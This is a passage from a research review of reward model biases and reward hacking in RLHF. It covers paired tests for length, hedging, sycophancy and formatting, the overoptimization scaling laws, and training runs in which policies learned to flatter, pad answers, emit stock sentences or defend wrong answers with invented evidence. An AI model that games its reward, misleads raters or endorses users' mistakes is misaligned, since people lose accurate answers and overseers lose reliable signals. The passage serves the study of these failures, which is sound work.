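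A search that finds no high-scoring nonsense is weak evidence of safety unless it covers every possible response, which is feasible only for very short ones. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every single-token response in the vocabulary and found large differences between reward models trained on similar objectives. This is consistent with quirks being specific to individual networks, at least for very short text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, covering every two-token response would mean scoring 10 billion of them.

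### Short phrases that many AI judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw one of their own training runs collapse into replies similar to the stock opening sentence. They then found, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, that many AI judges accept short, readable but worthless phrases as correct answers to a wide range of questions.

This is the borderline case mentioned earlier. The phrases resemble an adversarial input on one of the four tests, because people reject them, but they behave like a systematic bias on the other three. Separately trained judges make the same mistake, and the phrases keep working when the question changes. Ordinary training can also reach them easily, since a reference model often begins an answer with words like these and the policy only has to learn to stop there.

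The definition of an adversarial input combines two properties, being narrow and looking wrong, which usually occur together but don't here. The phrases are also much easier to spot than jargon or flattery. A developer who reads ten outputs will see that something has gone wrong, but one who only checks whether several AI judges agree may not notice, because the judges may all make the same mistake.

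The result of the first test also depends on who the rater is. Human raters reject the phrase, so the error is in the reward model. But many developers use AI judges to produce the comparisons. If the judge accepts the phrase, the same mistake is a rater error, and a reward model that imitates the judge perfectly will make it too.

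## Paired tests for systematic biases

Researchers can test for a systematic bias without training an attacker. They change one feature of a response, such as its length or tone, and keep everything else the same, including whether the answer is correct. The reward model then scores both versions. If the altered version scores higher across many prompts, the reward model favours that change.

### Why correlation is weaker evidence

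A simpler check is to score many ordinary responses and see whether the longer ones score higher, but this can get the direction of a length bias wrong. Fein and colleagues ran this check on RewardBench 2 for five reward models, and length correlated positively with score for all five, from 0.27 to 0.61. When they padded correct answers to maths problems, however, four of the five models became less likely to choose the correct answer over a wrong one, the opposite of what one would expect from the correlations.

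One reason is that longer answers often contain more, so a reward model that responded only to content would still tend to score them higher. Length and score can also vary together across prompts, because prompts that invite longer answers may happen to be ones whose answers score well. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, the correlation between length and score had an average absolute value of 0.32 when Fein and colleagues pooled the responses to all prompts, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. The subject matter may also explain part of the reversal, since the padding test used only school mathematics.

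Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a similar problem inside the network. A reward model's score is a sum of contributions from its layers, so its parts can easily be ranked by how much they contributed to one response's lead over another. Nadaf then swapped the activity of individual parts between the two responses and measured how much the score changed. The parts that contributed most were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another.

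Changing only one feature of a response is hard. A language model asked to lengthen an answer will also reword it, and the rewording may affect the reward model's score. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite every response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it from the result, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites contain GPT-4o's typical phrasing, so its effect on the scores should largely cancel out.

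The results of such tests are usually win rates. A lopsided win rate is easy to misread because it shows the direction of a preference and how consistent it is, but not its size, which is what matters in training. Suppose raters choose the version with bold type 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that imitates them perfectly scores bold type 0.32 points higher. If the two versions in each pair differ only in bold type, even this small advantage makes the bold version win 100% of the time. Fein and colleagues got closer to measuring the size of a preference by checking whether it was strong enough to outweigh a wrong answer.

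### Long, hedged and agreeable answers

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a small language model attempt each maths problem 100 times. They kept one correct and one wrong solution for each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had the same model pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. Each reward model then compared the wrong solution with the short correct one and with the long correct one. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

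The table shows these results and those of two other tests, one for hedging and one for agreement with the user. The Skywork Llama 8B model is the main target of the gibberish search.

| Reward model | Chooses short correct over wrong | Chooses long correct over wrong | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
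| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of normal length, so its 83.7% result reflects the padding rather than the mathematics. It would presumably have favoured padded incorrect solutions just as strongly, though the test didn't include any.

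The four newer models erred in the other direction. AllenAI's model chose the wrong solution in 18.8% of pairs when the correct one was short and in 43.8% when it was long. Some dislike of padding is reasonable, since a school maths problem that takes 171 words to solve doesn't need 477. But a dislike strong enough to reverse the verdict on correctness in a quarter of pairs is clearly too strong. (If the small model introduced mistakes while padding, part of the penalty was deserved.)

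The hedging test used multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. A direct answer read "The answer is" followed by the option, and a hedged one began by admitting to not being entirely sure. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, with a direct wrong answer last. Instead, hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (Their text gives this as a percentage, but the breakdown by model shows that it is in points.)

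Some results were much more extreme than the averages. On the maths questions, the Skywork Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both versions gave the same wrong answer, it chose the direct one in more than 99% of pairs. The one clear exception to the overall pattern was AllenAI's model, which preferred hedged wrong answers to direct ones 62.6% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions.

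The preference for a direct tone could do harm because it barely changed when the answer was wrong or the question was too hard for the reward model. On questions the Skywork Llama model otherwise got right, it chose the direct version of the correct answer 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 87% to 100% on questions it otherwise got wrong. The test is harsh, though, because the answers came without any working. The reward model had to recognise the correct answer unaided, and tone was one of the few other cues available. Tone might matter less if the answers included full worked solutions.

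In the agreement test, the user's message included a suggested answer. Fein and colleagues kept only questions where the reward model ranked the correct option first without the suggestion. Every model switched from the correct answer to a user's wrong one at least 23.7% of the time.

Not all of these changes are due to flattery, however. When the user suggested the *correct* answer, the models should have kept choosing it every time, but the Skywork Llama model did so only 89.3% of the time and DeBERTa 60.2%. An extra sentence in the prompt can evidently disturb a ranking in other ways. DeBERTa agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. AllenAI's model showed the clearest deference, siding with users 99.6% of the time when they were right and 58.3% of the time when they were wrong. This deference can also help, because on questions the model got wrong without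 a suggestion, a correct one led it to the right answer 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A user's opinion is evidence, but it shouldn't override what the reward model can already judge.

Fein and colleagues also varied the order of the options in the question. On maths questions, DeBERTa was 37 points more accurate when the correct option came last. The newer models' bias towards the first option ranged from zero to 24 points. A policy can't reorder a user's list, so this bias is hard to exploit directly, but a policy could learn to guess the first option when it doesn't know the answer.

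Their last finding, that reward models favour the writing style of particular language models, is weaker than the others because it rests on correlation. For 4,800 responses, they measured how much more likely each text was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with its score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, and the largest was 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the Skywork Llama model gave lower scores to text typical of two older Llama 2 chat models. This may be a bias toward a familiar style, but newer language models may also write better answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the same content written in both styles.

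### What people think of the same pairs

Jargon and vagueness have no answer key like the one for a maths problem, so Bharadwaj and colleagues used human judgements as the standard. They tested five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and collected three votes on each of 100 pairs per feature.

The four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, whereas people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models had almost no preference about jargon, so their error was failing to penalize it as people did. They also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time.

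Lists gave a different result. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. The reward models also chose flattering versions no more often than people, who picked them about half the time. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models' result doesn't conflict with the agreement test, because these flattering responses validated the user's opinion on questions such as whether modern art is lazy, while Fein and colleagues' reward models had to endorse a factual mistake.

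Disagreement among the human raters probably inflates the 39.4% average disagreement between models and people. Bharadwaj and colleagues report average agreement among the three raters, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or slightly less if some of them voted for a tie. The raters reached 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery. They leaned toward shorter answers overall, but the majority verdict on any single pair was close to random, so no reward model could have matched it reliably. Comparing overall rates is safer because they average over many votes.

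Agreement was much higher on vagueness, at 85.7%, but three of the study's authors did the rating, because the questions required expert knowledge, and they knew what the test was for. The gaps for jargon and length are therefore the best supported. In both cases, paid raters with no stake in the outcome clearly leaned against a feature that the reward models tolerated or favoured.

### Lists, bold type and emojis

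Formatting suits paired tests because an experimenter can remove it without changing the content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made 200 pairs for each of six patterns: bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. Each pair consisted of a response containing the pattern and the same response with only that pattern removed.

GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the version with the pattern in all six tests, 76% to 90% of the time. The reward models varied more. ArmoRM, whose developers trained it to score several qualities separately, chose the version with bold type 98% of the time but the version with links only 27%, and it was almost neutral on lists. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds the number of paragraphs to the features that may sway a reward model.

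For FsfairX, one of these reward models, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also counted the patterns in the 700,000 comparisons behind it. From those counts, it is possible to work out how often a response with a given pattern had won its comparison, and to set this beside the paired test:

| Pattern | Responses with it that won in the training data | Pairs in which FsfairX scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
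| Lists | 58% | 68.5% |
| Bold type | 58% | 95.5% |
| Links | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 45% | 15% |

The direction matches in all six rows, and the order nearly matches too, so FsfairX probably learned these preferences from its data. The table can't show whether the network amplified a slight preference into a strong one because, as explained earlier, a model that perfectly imitated a 58% preference would also score the response with the pattern higher in every pair. The left-hand column also probably understates the preference in the data, because it includes comparisons in which both responses had the pattern.

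A second experiment supports the link to the data more directly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every response with bold type or lists from a collection of comparisons and trained a reward model on the remaining 71,600 pairs. The model was neutral on lists, choosing them 51.0% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. Adding about 100 of these pairs, or 0.14%, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%. About 500 pairs favoring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

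So a developer could accidentally introduce a bias with a very small batch of carelessly prepared data. The experiment made this as easy as possible, though, because nothing in the remaining data contradicted the added pairs. In ordinary data, responses with lists sometimes lose, which should weaken the preference.

### Where the biases come from

A reward model could pick up a bias from raters who hold it, from data in which a feature happens to correlate with quality, or by exaggerating a mild preference. The measurements suggest that different biases have different origins.

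The preference for lists comes mostly from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of the Skywork data and found that when only one of the two responses was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the paired test, the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. Imitating these raters more accurately would therefore not remove the preference. Neither measurement tests whether lists help readers, so neither shows whether the preference is a rater error.

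Researchers have long suspected that raters are also responsible for flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues used 23 features to describe each pair of responses in a set of human comparisons, then fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from those features. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's beliefs. They were also more likely to choose a truthful response. The model could adjust only for the features the researchers included, so this is better evidence than a plain correlation but weaker than a paired test.

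Later work has weakened and narrowed the case against raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering behaviour was slightly more common among preferred responses in four datasets. The paper's own analysis of three collections found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Raters who reward agreement with a reasonable claim aren't making a mistake. The problem arises if a reward model learns to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Fein and colleagues' results seem to fit this explanation, since the models that deferred to users also benefited when the users were right.

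The biases toward length and jargon are better explained by the tendency of both to accompany quality. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Yet people shown a padded answer next to a shorter version usually chose the shorter one. Answers with more jargon won slightly more often than they lost in ordinary comparisons, but lost about four times in five when jargon was the only difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs. Technical terms in ordinary answers probably also tend to come with technical knowledge, so a reward model fitted to those comparisons has little basis for distinguishing a preference for the terms from a preference for the knowledge.

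The evidence that reward models exaggerate people's preferences is weaker than it first appears. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs. The opposite signs are strong evidence of error, but they don't show that the models exaggerate a preference people have. The published win rates cannot settle that question. A direct test would compare the points a reward model gives a feature with the odds that raters choose the response with more of it. If raters choose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time, as in the training sample, jargon should be worth about 0.18 points, and a reward model that gives it 2 points has exaggerated.

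These biases may also have two other origins. One is the language model that developers start from when they build a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and Fein and colleagues' results are consistent with it. The two 8B Skywork models share a training process but start from different language models. On maths questions, the Llama-based one sided with a mistaken user 51.0% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the Qwen-based one. There was only one model of each kind, so some of the gap could be chance variation between training runs.

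The other source of systematic bias is the attempt to remove an earlier bias. Fein and colleagues describe the newer reward models' penalty on long answers as overcorrection. This makes length unusual among systematic biases, because some separately trained reward models favor long answers and others penalize them. By contrast, all five models penalized hedging and favored answers that agreed with mistaken users.

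AI judges used as raters can also introduce biases that people don't share. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for emojis and the three judges' preference for flattery were much stronger than any found in people.

### Biases nobody thought to test

Each of these paired tests was made because someone suspected a particular bias. A reward model could pass all of them and still favour, for example, answers that mention a famous scientist, because no one made pairs that differed in that way. Researchers have recently tried to automate the work of proposing biases to test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier system in which language models propose biases and test them over several rounds. They built one that learns from the results of its tests.

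Their system shows a language model, called the explainer, two responses to the same prompt and tells it which one scored higher. The explainer proposes specific behaviours that might account for the difference. A second language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He and colleagues then train the explainer to favour the kinds of proposals that pass.

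After this training, 38% to 48% of proposals passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o, which did not have this training, the figure was 35% to 38%. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter would pass by chance. More than half of the trained explainer's proposals still failed, even though they described real differences between the responses well enough to sound plausible. Anyone using such a system therefore has to run the edits rather than rely on the explanations alone.

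He and colleagues applied the method to 50 pairs of responses scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and found six candidate biases. Padding, polished language and assertive wording were already familiar. The others were restating details from the user's message, adding uses or topics the user had not asked about, and giving precise ranges of uncertainty. The last seems to conflict with the penalty on hedging, but both could be real if "80–90% confidence" sounds like expertise and "I'm not sure" sounds like ignorance. A paired test with both phrasings on the same answers would show whether a single reward model treats them differently.

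The six candidates have passed an automated check, but that doesn't establish them as biases. They come from only 50 pairs, and a language model merged and filtered the proposals. The filter was supposed to keep behaviours that seemed unrelated to real quality, which is a judgment the model could get wrong. Repeating a user's details, for example, can be helpful when it confirms that the answer addresses the right problem. As a further check, He and colleagues retrained the reward model on examples that opposed the six candidates. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on having found the right biases.

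Automatic discovery also works only for behaviours that already vary among ordinary responses and that a language model can describe. It can find padding and flattery but not the high-scoring gibberish, because the gibberish never appears in ordinary pairs and no instruction could get an editor to add a little more of it to an answer.

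## What policies learn in controlled training runs

A reward model can favour a feature that no policy learns to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of the Skywork Llama model, which gave high scores to gibberish. The auditors rewrote responses without changing their length and found that 10 of 17 candidate features were favoured by the reward model but disliked by a strong AI judge. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The auditors caution that a policy trained against this model might not learn any of these features. Finding out requires training a policy and examining what it writes.

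### A robot hand and some Reddit summaries

The robot hand that blocked the raters' view comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers fitted a reward model to people's choices between short video clips and trained simulated robots from scratch to score well on it. They had no reference model to keep the hand's behaviour sensible, yet it learned to do something that looked sensible. The raters accepted the result, and other reward models fitted to their choices would presumably have scored it highly too. According to OpenAI's account, the researchers addressed the raters' error by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

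In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and varied the KL penalty. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but human raters' preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The most heavily optimized policy wrote strange summaries with tripled question marks and phrases like "pls halp".

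On balance, the high scores for these summaries resemble the reward models' tolerance of jargon, a model error that anyone can describe and that affects many prompts. The case for calling the summaries adversarial inputs rests mostly on the fact that raters rejected them. The same tics appeared in summaries of different posts, so the high score did not depend on one exact string. A policy that had learned from Reddit would also have written such phrases occasionally before any optimization. It is harder to guess whether a separately trained reward model would have overrated them, since this one had only 1.3 billion parameters.

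The same study also contains a less obvious failure. Lamparth and colleagues note that the summaries grew longer during training, and that people preferred them less strongly once Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length. Raters were content with the longer summaries and rejected only the odd ones, which took stronger optimization to produce. In the worked example, padding likewise comes before the nonsense string, although the odd phrases must have been far more common at the start than that string.

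### Overoptimization against a stand-in for people

Plotting such a curve precisely takes many human judgments, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimized policies against these smaller models. Because the gold model could score any output without human judges, they could track the gold score throughout optimization.

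Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Measured from its starting value, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is about 7.4. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

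Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. Policy size made little difference, with the 1.2 and 6 billion parameter policies reaching their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

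The curves alone don't show what the policies were writing when the gold score fell, but best-of-n narrows the possibilities because it can make a response at most n times more likely. If one kind of overrated response made up a tenth of the outputs selected by best-of-60,000, the starting policy must have written that kind at least once in 600,000 responses on average. A string with a probability of one in a trillion is too unlikely to have contributed noticeably. The overrated outputs were probably mostly readable, because the starting policies had learned from human demonstrations.

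The reward model could still overrate readable outputs for different reasons. The outputs may have shared a describable feature such as length, in which case the reward model had a systematic bias. Or each may have scored too high because of something peculiar to its own wording. This second case fits neither failure neatly, because the text is ordinary and the error is not shared across outputs, and a paired test would probably miss it.

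The paper attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimization pushed the outputs outside the range of text on which the reward model was reliable. Such outputs need not be gibberish. In the paper's example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments with a similar set-up, Gao and his co-authors saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

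In this design, the gold model both provides the ratings and defines what is correct, so every error comes from the learned model. The paper calls this its main limitation and uses the robot hand as an example of the rater error that the design leaves out.

### Longer answers and more convincing ones

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the rise in a policy's score during training comes from longer answers. One way to measure this is to compare answers of similar length before and after training. Suppose short answers score 1 and long ones score 2, both before and after, and the policy goes from writing 30% long answers to 80%. Its average score rises from 1.3 to 1.8, although answers of a given length have not improved.

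Singhal and colleagues found that gains in reward came largely from longer answers across three datasets of helpfulness comparisons. They also trained policies with a reward based only on length, and these policies reproduced most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over the starting model. Either the longer answers were more useful, or the final evaluation shared the reward models' bias toward length.

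In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a policy's outputs were correct on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, which allow a cleaner test because they have answer keys. Training made the policies better at convincing these people but hardly better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the policies learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented and some selectively chosen.

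This is a clear case of rater error, because the raters themselves accepted the false arguments. The time limit probably made the effect larger, since raters with an afternoon to check the evidence would have caught more false arguments. But the limit was still realistic, because the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically spent less time on a comparison.

### Runs with newer models

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained three language models with standard reinforcement learning as a baseline for a proposed defence. When a user disagreed with a correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned it 34.1% of the time before training and 67.6% after. In separate runs that tested length, the same model's average output grew from 142 to 341 tokens. The other two models changed by similar amounts.

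The policies also improved in other respects. In the sycophancy runs, Llama's helpfulness score rose from 44.8 to 79.2, and GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 62.3% of the time. A policy that produced gibberish would not get these results. The other tests also suggest a systematic bias rather than adversarial inputs. The starting model already gave in about a third of the time, and averaging several reward models undid only about half of the increase in that rate. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the rate to 53.8% but lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points.

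Beigi and colleagues also examined the highest-scoring outputs, which few studies do. In the sample they plotted, 74 of the 106 top-scoring outputs in the sycophancy runs were exploits, as were 109 of 119 in the length runs. These exploits could be distinguished from good answers by the reward model's internal activity, though not by its score. Detectors trained on that activity for sycophancy also worked on length, and vice versa. Given one exploit and one genuine answer, they identified the exploit about 76% of the time, compared with 55% to 62% for transfer involving code gaming (cheating on programming tests).

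Lamparth and colleagues say that the two exploits occupy nearly identical regions of the reward model's representations, and that a policy trained to exploit one also does more of the other. "Nearly identical" seems strong given a detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time. Length and sycophancy also do not always go together. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight released models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the post.

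Sycophancy can also rise when nothing rewards it directly. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy only to exploit programming tasks, and it gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%. Lamparth and colleagues cite another experiment in which researchers fine-tuned five models on warmer-sounding conversations without a reward model, and the models affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more. An increase in a policy's sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that its reward model favoured sycophancy. A paired test on the reward model would show whether it did.

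Lamparth and colleagues ran the closest thing to an ordinary training run against the Skywork Llama model, and the policy changed little. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a KL penalty, using four random seeds, as the comparison condition for an experiment on length penalties. Average response length rose from 192 to 204 tokens. Accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 56%, and the policy's stated confidence in its answers barely changed. It abandoned correct answers under pushback 58% of the time, down from 65% before training.

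But the optimization was mild. Each run sampled only about 2,400 responses, four at each of 600 steps. No response could exceed 256 tokens, which is far too short for the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. The result still suggests that a short, penalized run against a current reward model can leave the policy largely unchanged.

Some developers now replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. Answers can grow longer under rubrics too. Lamparth and colleagues report that in a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, criteria rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones met more of these criteria, while criteria about leaving things out showed no such link. Each criterion may be sensible, but together they favour length because a policy that keeps adding material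 has more chances to meet a criterion and loses little for the padding.

### A bias that comes with good answers

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a bias that spreads even though the rater disfavors it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that when a prompt contained "can you", about half of the model's responses were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't mention it. The rater, GPT-4.1, ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst responses to each prompt became a training pair.

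When GPT-4.1 compared two similar responses that differed mainly in whether they contained the keyword "AI", it chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. In the training pairs, however, better responses tended to contain the keyword. It appeared only in the preferred response in 41.2% of pairs, and only in the rejected response in 0.12%. (When people labelled the responses, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.) The reward model fitted to these pairs came to favour the keyword itself, and scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs.

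Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, had the same result. Best-of-16 raised the share from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues also planted nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Nike and talk of self-preservation, and best-of-n amplified all of them.

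The reward model favored answers with the keyword, while the rater preferred those without it, so the model's error is a broad one. Asking a rater to compare the final policy's answers with the starting model's would easily miss this error, because the rater would prefer the new answers for being better overall. Only matched pairs isolate the keyword's effect. Jargon showed a weaker version of this pattern in the paired tests.

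A follow-up shows that the reward model need not be at fault. Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models to select the best of up to 16 responses from the biased policy. In matched pairs, all four scored the response with the keyword lower, yet the selected responses contained it more often as the number of responses to choose from grew. This happened because the selected responses were better and the policy produced few good ones without the keyword, not because of model or rater error. Best-of-n selection can't fix that, though reinforcement learning might eventually teach the policy to write good answers without the keyword.

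To isolate the reward model's contribution, they trained two ordinary models, in whose responses the keyword was not linked to quality, against reward models fitted to the biased pairs. At the checkpoints GPT-4.1 rated best, keyword use had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Both rates were still far below 100%, so the planted link inside the policy probably caused most of the main result. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of responses with the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2% when those responses were only slightly better than the rest, and did not raise it when they were no better.

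The experimenters built in the correlation and the policy needed no plan, so "tampering" here does not imply scheming. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training creates such correlations strong enough to matter.

### Choosing a standard for the result

Checking a trained policy against a separate standard, such as an answer key, can reveal rater errors that more ratings from the same people would not. Suppose raters approve 65% of a policy's answers before training and 80% after it, and the reward model predicted 82%. By the raters' standard, the policy improved by 15 points and the reward model's prediction was slightly too high. Now suppose an answer key shows that the share of correct answers rose only from 60% to 61%. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from raters approving more wrong answers.

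When the same judge supplies the training labels and evaluates the final policy, the evaluation can reveal only model error. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, the gold model filled both roles. The summarization study came close to this, because human raters judged the final summaries and the training pairs in much the same way. By these ratings, both studies could detect a policy that had moved away from its raters' preferences, but not one that had learned to satisfy mistaken preferences.

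AI judges raise the same difficulty. In Hahm and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 both ranked the training responses and judged the trained policies, and the policies' win rates rose along with the keyword's frequency. The training would have looked successful from the win rates alone, but Hahm and colleagues noticed the bias because they counted the keyword separately. They also compared GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro and found good agreement on pairs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but two judges with the same bias would also agree. Lamparth and colleagues, citing the rubric study, recommend a judge whose instructions are independent of the reward, because the scores of a judge that shares the reward's specification will tend to track the reward.

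The better standard doesn't have to be perfect, but its mistakes should differ from those in the training labels. Answer keys meet this condition for reading questions, and so does testing whether a policy keeps a correct answer when the user objects. For open-ended work, researchers could use experts, or give raters more time and the means to check claims. Counting a feature such as length is easier and doesn't require judging what is true, but someone has to suspect the feature first, and the count can't show whether more of it makes an answer worse.

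### Comparing the end states

The table also includes the two training runs by Tiwari and colleagues described earlier.

| Study | Objective | Strength of optimization | End state | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Model of people's choices between clips | Training from scratch, no reference model | Hand only appears to grasp the object | Narrow rater error |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Model of people's choices between summaries | Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty | Odd phrases that recur and that raters reject | Model error, fairly broad |
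| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Models of a larger reward model's choices | Mostly no KL penalty; best-of-n up to 60,000 | Gold score rises, then falls | Model error by design, width unknown |
| Singhal and colleagues | Models of helpfulness comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Longer answers | Systematic bias |
| Wen and colleagues | Stand-ins for human approval | Reinforcement learning | More convincing wrong answers | Systematic bias from rater error |
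| Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork 1.5B | Step-by-step maths score | Reinforcement learning | Elaborate wrong solutions | Largely systematic bias |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen 7B | Step-by-step maths score | Reinforcement learning, under 100 steps | One stock sentence for every problem | Borderline: worthless but readable and general |
| Beigi and colleagues | Reward models for chat and for length | Standard reinforcement learning | More sycophantic or much longer answers | Systematic bias |
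| Lamparth and colleagues, no length penalty | Skywork Llama model | 600 steps, KL penalty, 256-token limit | Little change | None visible |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Rubric checked by an AI judge | Reinforcement learning | Longer answers | Systematic bias |
| Hahm and colleagues | Model of comparisons between the policy's own outputs | Reinforcement learning and DPO | Keyword in every answer | Broad model error, planted by the researchers |

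None of these runs is known to have ended in long gibberish strings like those Zhang and colleagues found. Most of the policies produced readable text at the start of training, and many were penalized for moving away from it. Several researchers set out to measure length or sycophancy, so the table probably overstates their share of all reward hacking.

Averages could also hide a rare exploit. Suppose one of Beigi and colleagues' policies wrote a 2,048-token string of gibberish once per thousand responses, and each string scored 26 points above a normal answer. The average length would rise from 341 tokens to about 343, and the average score would rise by 0.026. Neither change would attract attention, but the strings would fill the top of a list of outputs sorted by score. Publishing that list next to a random sample of outputs would take little effort.

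## What has been seen in released models

Developers rarely publish the reward signals behind their commercial models, so outsiders who see a chatbot flatter people usually can't tell what its training rewarded. OpenAI has explained two cases in some detail: an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, much more flattering, and a series of models that kept mentioning goblins.

### The flattering update of April 2025

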